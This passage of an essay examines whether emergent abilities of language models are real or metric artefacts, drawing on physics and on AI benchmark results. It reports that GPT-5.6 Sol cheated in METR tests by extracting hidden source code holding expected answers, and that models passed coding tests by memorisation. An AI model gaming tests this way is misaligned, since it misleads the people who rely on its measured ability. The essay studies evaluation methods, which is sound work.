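Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class. The class may be the system's own parts, or a series of similar systems with a growing number *N* of particles. In the second case, the novel behaviour belongs to the limit of the series, where *N* is infinite. Butterfield doubts that "emergence" has a single best meaning, or needs one.

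On the 1948 definition, a property stops being emergent once somebody deduces it. Butterfield disagrees, and argues in a companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2010), that emergence is logically independent of reduction. He accepts something close to Nagel's account of reduction, so he has to explain how a valid deduction can lead to anything new. He answers that the theorist takes the limit first, and behaviour that no finite system shows can then be strictly deduced for the infinite one.

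*Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* also argues that reduction and emergence are compatible, and attributes their apparent conflict to a confusion of levels. Physicists reduce thermodynamics to statistical mechanics, which describes the same material in terms of its particles. Phase transitions can still emerge, because emergence here compares systems with few components to systems with many.

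Butterfield also finds a weaker kind of emergence in finite systems. If a roulette wheel has many narrow segments, half of them red, the chance of red is close to one half for almost any way of spinning it. The chance is exactly one half only in the limit of infinitely many segments, but approximate equality is enough for a casino. Under a stricter standard of equality, or a range of spins that includes stranger ones, the same wheel may no longer count as fair. Its emergent fairness is relative to a tolerance, much as the emergence of an ability is relative to how far above guessing a model must score.

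### Boiling kettles and finite magnets

Physicists describe many phase transitions with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. For a magnet, this is the magnetisation, the average direction of the atoms' magnetic moments, or spins. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives the example of a fridge magnet, which loses its magnetisation above about 450°C.

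The Ising model is the standard mathematical model of a magnet. Each of its *N* sites has a spin of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. Butterfield begins with a single spin in an external magnetic field. If *h* is the strength of the field relative to the temperature, the average spin is tanh *h*, which rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as the field goes from strongly negative to strongly positive.

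Now suppose, as an extreme simplification, that all *N* spins must always point the same way. They respond to the field like one spin that is *N* times as strong, so the magnetisation is:

*m* = tanh(*Nh*)

| Number of spins | *h* = 0.001 | *h* = 0.01 | *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve is smooth for every finite *N*, but its slope at zero field is *N*. Only an infinite magnet has a magnetisation that jumps from −1 to +1 as the field passes zero.

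Spins in a real magnet can point in different directions, but Butterfield describes the same pattern for magnets below the critical temperature. Physicists calculate quantities such as magnetisation from the logarithm of a sum with one exponential term for each possible state of the system. A finite Ising magnet has finitely many states, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so these quantities cannot have a true discontinuity. This was not always obvious to physicists, and at a meeting in 1937 Hendrik Kramers held a vote on whether a true discontinuity requires an infinite system.

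Taken literally, the argument implies that water in a kettle never boils, since it contains finitely many molecules. Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if the corresponding infinite system has a singularity. We can also require that *N* be large enough or the change steep enough. "Large enough" is vague, but the ordinary word "boil" is vague too. Butterfield adds that only the steep, smooth change in the finite system is physically real, while the infinite limit is a way of describing it.

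Boiling is a real change even though it is smooth under close inspection, so smoothness alone doesn't make a change a mirage. But this doesn't show that jumps in benchmark scores are real, because physicists have reasons to trust magnetisation that nobody has for trusting exact match.

Symmetry is one of them. Without an external field, reversing every spin leaves a magnet's energy unchanged, so the laws favour neither direction. Nonzero magnetisation means the material has settled into one of them. Zero is therefore a special value that no physicist chose, and it stays special if we use the cube of the magnetisation instead. The closest equivalent in a benchmark is the score for guessing on multiple-choice questions, since guessing treats all the options alike, but exact match on a long sum has no such symmetry.

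Another reason is that no fixed scale keeps the change gradual at every system size, although we can always choose one that makes it gradual for a magnet of a given size. In the simplified example, the scale arctanh(*m*)/100 turns the curve for 100 spins into a straight line with slope 1. On that same scale, the line has slope 100 for 10,000 spins and slope 10,000 for a million spins.

This test needs two separate variables, the changing field and the size of the magnet. A graph of an emergent ability has only one, model scale, which is on the horizontal axis. Answer length does not provide a second, because in the derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues it only shifts the exact-match curve along a logarithmic axis.

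The two variables need not come from physics. Rizi describes a network in which each pair of points has the same chance of a link. In the infinite limit, the share of points in the largest connected cluster is zero until the average number of links per point passes one, and positive after that. The order parameter is this share, the control variable is the chance of a link, and the size of the network can grow independently of both.

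Finally, physicists can check a claimed transition against measurements that don't depend on the original choice of order parameter. Rizi notes that at a magnet's critical temperature, the distance over which spins influence one another and the time the material takes to settle both grow without limit. Materials with very different microscopic structures also follow the same mathematical laws near their critical points.

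### Novelty without a jump

Physicists also disagree about whether emergence has much to do with abrupt change. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that the whole system has and its individual parts lack, such as the shininess of a piece of gold, which a single gold atom doesn't have. He reviews a dozen other characteristics that people associate with emergence but leaves them all out of the definition, because nobody has established that they are necessary or sufficient for novelty.

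McKenzie's definition of emergence includes neither discontinuity nor unpredictability. When water boils at ordinary pressure, its density changes abruptly, but McKenzie sees only a quantitative difference between liquid and gas. One can get from one state to the other without any sudden change by first raising the pressure and temperature far enough. In glasses, by contrast, new properties appear gradually as the material cools. McKenzie classes discontinuity as an objective characteristic and unpredictability as a subjective one, which depends on how the investigator thinks about the system. The two correspond closely to sharpness and unpredictability in the dispute over language models.

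Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, apply a similar view to language models. They trace the idea to Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", from which Wei and colleagues also took the term. Anderson was interested in how the symmetric laws of physics stop being informative about larger systems, in which the symmetry is often broken. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to mean new variables and laws that describe the larger system without reference to its microscopic details.

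Krakauer and colleagues use fluid dynamics as an example. A complete molecular description of a liquid tracks the position and momentum of every particle. Engineers replace it with a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, and can still predict how the liquid will flow. Krakauer and colleagues call this coarse-graining and consider it the minimum requirement for emergence. The system must have a new, compressed description that remains predictive, but that description doesn't have to appear suddenly.

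Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system. In physics and chemistry, simple components following simple rules produce complex behaviour on their own. In brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from outside, through evolution, learning or training data. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually. Good performance may therefore show only that training has programmed the network to perform well, in which case they would hardly call it emergent.

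If a computer program works only once a programmer has written the last control loop, its performance jumps from zero to full marks when she adds it, but nobody would call the result emergent. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump on a benchmark likewise does not establish that a network has reorganised itself. Researchers have to look inside the network for a compressed mechanism that explains the behaviour.

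They also doubt the comparison with phase transitions. Temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" refers to a great many interdependent parameters or pieces of text, and nobody has shown that abilities have distinct phases.

The most instructive case that Krakauer and colleagues discuss doesn't involve scaling. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as possible emergence because a model of the board compactly describes what matters for the next move. They remain cautious because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network uses it to choose moves was weak.

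If they are right, the dispute about metrics concerns the wrong property, because neither a jump nor steady improvement would settle whether an ability is emergent, even if it appeared under every metric.

### A term with its own definition

Wei and colleagues can reply to this that they defined "emergent ability" explicitly, and that a technical term need not keep its older sense. Chemists, for example, call petrol organic, although the word means something different in farming. Krakauer and colleagues quote the definition and acknowledge that emergence in general has no single accepted definition.

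The definition is also closer to philosophical accounts of emergence than they suggest. Smaller models are not parts of a larger one, so it doesn't fit accounts based on parts and wholes. But it resembles Butterfield's account, which compares systems of increasing size, because an emergent ability is novel relative to the smaller models. It lacks his requirement of robustness, so an ability that appeared or disappeared depending on the wording of the prompt, or on the random seed used in training, could satisfy the 2022 definition but not his.

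The defence works for the bare claim that three-digit addition emerged in the GPT-3 family, which can be true even though nobody has found a coarse-grained description of how the model adds. It works less well for the way Wei and colleagues framed the claim. They invoked Anderson and compared the change to a phase transition, which invited readers to infer that something inside the network had reorganised, and a graph of scores cannot support that inference.

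Krakauer and colleagues go too far in the other direction if they mean that jumps are of no interest. They are asking what kind of system a language model is, but someone deciding whether to release the next model may care a great deal about a sudden rise in its abilities, even if the rise doesn't meet a physicist's definition of emergence.

### Dependent on the observer and still objective

We still need a metric when we look inside the network. A coarse-grained description must be predictive, but its predictions are rarely perfect, so someone must decide what it should predict and how accurately. Rizi makes these choices explicit by asking whether a limited number of large-scale variables can describe the phenomena of interest "within a specified tolerance", and which way of simplifying the data minimises a chosen measure of distortion.

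Rizi accepts that what people call emergent usually depends on their knowledge, tools and perspective. Few would use the word for red and green paint turning brown when mixed, but a physicist trying to explain the change in terms of quantum mechanics would not find it trivial. Rizi nevertheless denies that emergence depends only on the observer, because emergent behaviour can have measurable signatures, such as the flow of information between parts of a system.

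Temperature is proportional to the average squared speed of the particles, and in Rizi's formula its relative uncertainty is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of particles. For 100 particles that is 10 percent, and for 10²² particles it is one part in a hundred billion. Temperature has no natural threshold at which it comes into existence. A physicist chooses how much uncertainty to tolerate, and the formula then determines how many particles are needed. A tolerance of 1 percent requires 10,000 particles, and a tolerance of 0.1 percent requires a million.

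Rizi compares temperature to multi-digit arithmetic in language models, an ability that appears only at sufficient scale. The comparison fits gradual improvement better than a jump, since nothing sudden happens to temperature as particles are added.

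## When an all-or-nothing metric is the right one

For many of the tasks people give to language models, the use of the answer determines how much error is tolerable, whereas a physicist can choose a tolerance for temperature. Sometimes no error is tolerable, and defenders of all-or-nothing metrics argue that in those cases a jump under such a metric matters in its own right.

### Exact answers

Wei defends all-or-nothing scoring with the example of addition. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks giving it partial credit is unhelpful for testing addition, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He adds that researchers work to raise benchmark scores, so a benchmark should reward the behaviour people care about.

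Niroula gives the example of 250 + 130 and objects that edit distance would rate 381, 038 and −380 as equally good answers. This is slightly off, because turning 038 into 380 takes two edits under the usual definition. The correct counts, with each character treated as one token, are still strange:

| Answer to 250 + 130 | Edits needed to reach 380 | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|
| 381 | 1 | 1 |
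| 379 | 2 | 1 |
| 038 | 2 | 342 |
| −380 | 1 | 760 |

When the correct sum is 380, edit distance ranks −380 above 379, while numerical error ranks 379 above −380. The instruction to add two numbers gives no reason to prefer either ranking. But both metrics give a perfect score only to 380, and exact match relies only on this agreement.

Partial credit is arbitrary unless the way an answer will be used determines how much an error matters. For a shopper adding up prices to see whether she has enough cash, it matters little if the total is off by one, so numerical error is a better metric than exact match. Someone making a bank transfer needs the exact total. Wei's argument therefore supports exact match only for particular uses of arithmetic.

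### The one-metre hurdle

In a post on Windows on Theory, Barak compares a language model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually as she trains, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height approaches one metre.

How sharply it rises depends on the athlete's consistency as well as on the hurdle. Suppose the heights of her jumps follow a normal distribution around her current average. The table gives her chance of clearing the hurdle if the standard deviation is 5 centimetres and if it is 20:

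| Average height | Chance of clearing (standard deviation 5 cm) | Chance of clearing (standard deviation 20 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | less than 0.01% | 16% |
| 0.9 m | 2% | 31% |
| 1.0 m | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 m | 98% | 69% |
| 1.2 m | more than 99.9% | 84% |

Both athletes' average heights rise in the same steps, but only the consistent athlete's clearance rate rises suddenly. At an average of 0.9 metres, she almost never clears the hurdle, while the erratic athlete clears it nearly a third of the time. Anyone who needs to know how often an athlete clears the hurdle has to count clearances, because the average height does not determine that rate.

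Barak concludes that not all emergent abilities are mirages, because many real tasks resemble the hurdle. His main example is reasoning. The many steps in a long argument must all succeed, and one wrong step can make the later steps wrong too.

### Who sets the threshold

The comparison works because the hurdle is one metre high whatever the athletes can do. Suppose instead that a coach finds that most of his squad jump between 0.90 and 0.96 metres, and sets the passing height at 0.93 metres. The pass rate will rise sharply as the squad improves, but nobody needs to jump 0.93 metres. Schaeffer and colleagues picked their cutoffs for reconstructed images in much the same way, to show that the choice of cutoff could produce a sharp rise.

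An all-or-nothing metric makes sense when the outcome has a threshold, the use of the answer determines where that threshold lies, and an answer that falls just short has little value. A password meets all three conditions, because it doesn't work if even one of its twelve characters is wrong. A driving test meets only some of them. The licensing authority needs a pass mark to decide who may drive, but a candidate who misses it by one point drives about as well as one who just reaches it. Pass or fail is therefore the right metric for issuing licences, though it is a poor way to study how people learn to drive.

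The value of near misses can also enter the score directly. Suppose *s* is the share of a task that a model gets done, from 0 to 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that explore unfamiliar software, uses two averages over *N* tasks:

partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_*N*)/*N*

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with *s* = 1)/*N*

The partial score values a half-finished task at half a finished one, and the binary score values it at nothing. Most uses lie somewhere between. If unfinished work is worth a fraction *w* of its nominal share, then:

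value = binary score + *w* × (partial score − binary score)

This equals the binary score when *w* = 0 and the partial score when *w* = 1. An all-or-nothing metric is appropriate when *w* is close to 0. *w* can also be negative, since a half-completed bank transfer may be worse than no transfer.

### Formatting and drafts

Exact match is often stricter than users need. If the target is 9724, it gives no credit for "9,724" or "The answer is 9724", although almost anyone who asked would accept either. An evaluator can fix this by converting all answers to a common form before comparing them. The metric is still all-or-nothing, but it now counts an answer as correct when the user would.

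Without this step, a jump may mean only that larger models have learned the expected format, as with the repaired Qwen2.5 models. But the format is sometimes part of the task. If a payment program can't read numbers with commas, the answer "9,724" fails even when the number is right.

Near misses can be very valuable when a person will correct the draft. A translation with two clumsy sentences may save its editor most of the work, but how much it saves depends on how easily she can find the faults. A report missing its last page and a report with one wrong figure might receive the same partial score, yet she can see at once that the page is missing, while she has to check every figure to find the wrong one.

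### Finished and unfinished computer work

Results from current tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating a computer, often include both kinds of score. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 office, creative and technical tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the company's rules, collect receipts from several programs, react to an email that arrives while it is working, and submit the form.

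When the agent stops, the evaluator compares the state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. XLANG Lab uses full completion as its main metric but considers pass or fail alone too coarse for such long tasks. The first two columns of figures below show its June 2026 results for models that could take several actions per step, and the last column is calculated from them.

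| Model | Tasks completed (percent) | Partial score | Partial score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42 |

Claude Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 got further on the tasks it failed and has a slightly higher partial score. By the formula for value, Opus 4.7 is ahead unless *w* is above about 0.9. Few people would value a half-filed expense claim that highly, so the completion rate gives the better ranking for this kind of work. Neither ranking is secure, because the partial scores differ by 0.6 points and the completion rates by five or six tasks. GPT-5.5 was cheaper, at about $25 per task against $34.

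The completion rates are far higher than the partial scores would suggest if checkpoints were independent. An agent with a 54.8 percent chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would complete fewer than one task in ten million. Opus 4.8 completed one in five, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, and nobody could have worked out its completion rate from its partial score.

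The results also support Barak's point about long chains of steps. No model in XLANG Lab's comparison by task length completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high. An agent could in principle catch and repair an early mistake, but those XLANG Lab analysed spent less than 7 percent of their activity on recovery and repair.

In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2 percent completion and a partial score of 53.3 for its largest model. That puts the model above Opus 4.8 on completion and below it on partial score, but the completion lead is less than one task out of 108.

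OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published for the model's September 2026 launch, reports only partial scores: 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are not comparable with the June results because they come from a later release of the benchmark and cover only a subset of 82 tasks that work offline. An agent with a partial score of 72.6 percent could have completed as many as 59 of the 82 tasks, or none if it always got about three quarters of the way. OpenAI recommends the model for filling out online forms and updating customer records. Customers who want to leave the agent alone with this work need the completion rate, though the partial score may be informative to those who plan to supervise it.

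### Thirty-two steps into a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

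The number of completions shows whether a model can take over such a network on its own. The average number of steps completed measures how much of the attack a model can carry out before a human has to step in, and it can distinguish between models that never finish.

Three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6. Most of the difference in the averages therefore comes from the three complete attacks. The average would have been the same if all ten attempts had stopped at step 22 and none had achieved a takeover.

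A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These samples are small. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent has about a one-in-four chance of completing the attack three or fewer times in ten attempts, and about the same chance of completing it six or more times.

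Near misses probably matter here too. An attacker who has completed 22 of the 32 steps may already have stolen passwords or files, so a company would be wrong to count the attack as a failure. Repeated attempts also make a takeover more likely. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 30 percent of the time, five attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one takeover. In The Last Ones, no one defends the network and setting off an alert carries no penalty, so trying again takes only computing time. On a defended network, the first failed attempt might give the attacker away.

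AISI has since built harder networks. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on one with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The goal was to recover one administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

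When evaluators have not planned a route, they have no fixed list of steps to give credit for, so full completion is the natural metric. Its drawback is that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero doesn't show whether the model came close. The sharp change from no successes to success on every attempt is not evidence that the ability emerged with scale, because it occurred between successive products, which may differ in much more than scale.

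Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports one of AISI's caveats, that a misconfigured router let the attacking model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The runs still count as complete successes because the models achieved the stated goal, but they are weaker evidence than AISI intended of how the models would fare against a properly configured network.

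### How reliable is reliable enough?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises many pass-or-fail results in one number, the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human needs to do it, at which METR estimates the model has a 50 percent chance of success. The same results give an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter because the model has to be more reliable.

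A model's 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, is shorter than its 50 percent horizon. How much shorter depends on how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If the odds halve each time the task length doubles, raising them from 1 to 1 (50 percent) to 4 to 1 (80 percent) requires tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours has an 80 percent horizon of two hours. If each doubling divides the odds by only 1.4 (the square root of 2), the 80 percent horizon is one sixteenth of the 50 percent horizon, or half an hour.

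The right level of reliability depends on the use, not on the curve. A programmer who can immediately spot a failed attempt and easily run another may be content with 50 percent. But even 80 percent is low for work that no one checks, since ten tasks in a row would all succeed only 11 percent of the time.

The choice between a 50 and an 80 percent success threshold may affect the measured rate of progress less than it affects the horizon itself. If the odds of success fall with task length in the same way for every model, the two horizons always differ by the same factor and double at the same pace. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months at both thresholds. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80 percent had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

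### When the model cheats

Any pass-or-fail metric also needs a definition of passing. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 percent time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
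|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This suits someone who wants to use the model to write software, because an answer taken from the test is no use to them. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass the tests by any means. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

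METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. The result therefore depends on the metric, as critics of emergence would expect, but the choice between the first and last rows should depend on the purpose of the measurement. An employer and someone studying how models exploit flaws in software have reasons to choose different rows.

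### Good rules and faulty tests

Fixing a bug seems a good case for all-or-nothing scoring, since a change that leaves the bug in place or breaks something else is usually of little use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 such problems from open-source Python projects. A model is given the code and a description of the bug, and gets credit only if its change passes every hidden test.

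In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. About a third of the 138 had tests that were too strict. In one case, the tests import a new function, `get_annotation`, that the bug description never names, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Nearly a fifth had tests for things the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check for two other bugs.

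These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If the problems OpenAI did not audit are sound, a model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so the slower progress near the top may be due more to the tests than to the models.

Models can also pass tests that they should fail. OpenAI found signs that every model it probed had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

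OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others check so little that incomplete ones pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, broken tasks account for at least 10 percentage points of that 80.3 percent.

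Some of these passes may be deserved, because a correct solution also passes a test that is too easy, but others may not be. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Partial credit wouldn't solve these problems. An evaluator could score each change by the share of tests it passes, but when a test file can't import `get_annotation`, none of the tests in that file run. A correct solution that uses another name would still fail them all. Requiring a fix to work is a good rule, but the faulty tests can fail a fix that works.

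### Construct validity

Psychologists call the trait or ability a test is supposed to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect that construct. SWE-bench Verified is supposed to measure the ability to fix software, but a score that depends on guessing or remembering a function's name also reflects luck or memory.

Suppose only the largest models in a family have memorised enough release notes to pass the faulty problems. The pass rate on these problems would then jump, but this would not show that the ability to fix software had emerged, however carefully the author had named the metric.

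Time horizons raise similar questions. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability can sharply raise a model's horizon within the flat range, because difficulty there barely changes with human time. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that help assess their construct validity.

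The need for a clear pass or fail also influences which tasks evaluators choose. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with mechanical scoring favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predict. The OpenAI and METR data differ in tasks, users and how success is judged, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from mechanical scoring.

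METR has begun to include tasks that computers cannot score automatically. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), covers some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Usefulness is also an all-or-nothing standard, but here the researchers the evaluations were meant for judged whether they met it.

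## Whether graded metrics make jumps predictable

A person who needs fully correct answers has good reason to score by exact match, but may still use a graded metric to forecast when models will start producing them. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) argued that changing the metric removes both the sharpness and the unpredictability of emergent abilities. But a score that rises smoothly under a graded metric may still be hard to predict, just as an exchange rate is very hard to forecast even though it usually moves in small steps. An exact-match score that jumps may be easy to predict, since even an abrupt change like water boiling can happen at a known temperature.

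### Unpredictable by what method?

According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took the 2022 account of emergent abilities as evidence that nobody could forecast them. "Unpredictable" can mean several things here.

It may mean only that nobody predicted the ability. That is a statement about history, and it can be true simply because nobody tried.

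A stronger claim is that extrapolating the same metric from smaller models fails. If four small models each solve none of 100 problems, any simple curve fitted to their scores stays at zero. But the failure depends on the amount of data as well as the method. On 100,000 problems, the same four models might score 0.002, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25 percent, and a forecaster could see that the score rises fivefold with each model.

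The strongest claim is that no available method predicts the ability. This claim needs much more evidence because it also covers methods that use other metrics or fine-tune the small models. It stops being true once somebody invents a method that works. Hempel and Oppenheim's definition of emergence is similarly relative to the theories of the day.

These claims are all relative to a method and a body of data, but they are still true or false. Wei wrote in 2023 that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Anyone with the models and their scores can check claims like this.

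### The surrogate test

One response to the mirage paper proposed a test based only on prediction. The test uses surrogate metrics, which are graded metrics that stand in for the one people care about. Under this test, the emergence of an ability is a mirage if a forecaster can extrapolate a smoothly rising surrogate to predict whether the model now in training will have the ability. If no surrogate allows this, the ability is emergent in the sense that matters to anyone who has to prepare for it.

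Wei agreed in 2023 that such a surrogate would be "very significant", but had not seen "any substantial evidence" that one could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. He called it an open question and outlined a possible approach, in which a forecaster would measure loss and accuracy in several small models, predict a large model's loss, and then convert that loss into an exact-match score.

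The test is useful, but it makes whether an ability counts as a "mirage" depend on the state of forecasting. An ability could fail the test one year and pass it three years later without any change in the models. The result also depends on the forecast's required accuracy and lead time.

### How small errors grow

The two-step procedure can go wrong even when the surrogate is smooth and forecast well. Suppose a model's true per-token accuracy will be 0.90, and a forecaster predicts 0.93. On a 20-token answer with independent errors, the true exact-match score is 0.90²⁰, or 0.12, but the forecast is 0.93²⁰, or 0.23. An error of three percentage points in the surrogate almost doubles the exact-match forecast. For a 100-token answer, the same error would make the forecast about 27 times the true score.

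The damage also depends on where the model is on the curve:

| True per-token accuracy | Forecast | True exact match, 20 tokens | Forecast exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The method will seem accurate when tested on weak models, because the predicted and actual scores are both close to zero. The large errors occur in the steep part of the curve, where people most want a forecast.

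An error in predicted per-token accuracy affects forecasts of timing less than forecasts of the score. With the exponent of −0.5 used earlier to illustrate the power law, a model needs about 2.1 times as many parameters for a per-token accuracy of 0.93 as for 0.90. The forecaster who predicts 23 percent instead of 12 is therefore wrong by about one doubling of model size, whatever the length of the answer. That may be accurate enough for someone who only wants to know roughly when an ability will arrive.

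The forecaster also has to convert the surrogate into the final score. If only one string of tokens counts as correct, this is arithmetic, because the total loss on that string gives the probability that the model writes it. But many programs can solve the same programming problem, so the loss on one reference solution does not determine how often a model's programs will work. The forecaster then has to learn the relation from models scored on both metrics. If all of those models score zero on the final metric, the forecaster cannot tell from them at what surrogate value success begins.

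### Counting rare successes

Small models may seem to score zero only because the test is too coarse to register rare successes. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed this with PassUntil, a method that samples answers to the same question until a fixed number *r* of them are correct, usually one or two. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated chance of success is *r*/*K*. When *r* is 1, a model whose first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000 gets an estimate of 0.005 percent. Sampling stops after about 100,000 attempts if the model has not succeeded.

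PassUntil is still an all-or-nothing metric. Hu and colleagues object to replacing exact match with a smoother metric, because doing so does not explain the sudden rise in the score that people care about.

From the scaling law for loss, they derived a law for the success rate of a model with *N* parameters:

success rate = exp(−*cN*^(−*α*))

This is the 2023 derivation's formula for exact match, with the answer's length absorbed into the constant *c*. Plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log *N* gives a straight line, which a forecaster can extend.

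Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the law to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the largest model's score. They did this both for the average score and for each question separately, using loss to help with questions the small models almost never solved. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and the task in Emoji Movie is to name the film that a row of emojis represents.

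| Task and model series | Actual success rate (percent) | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The 0.05 percent deviation highlighted in the abstract is the result for the first row. On Emoji Movie, the forecast by question was 19 percent too high. The range was also short. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next, and because the amount of training text grew with model size, it used about 2.6 times as much compute.

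Some abilities did not follow the law. On five of the eight tasks whose solved examples follow deliberately unusual patterns, the curve bent away from the straight line, and progress sped up as models grew. The other three tasks lacked data because the smallest models never succeeded. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to these results afterwards but did not claim to have forecast them.

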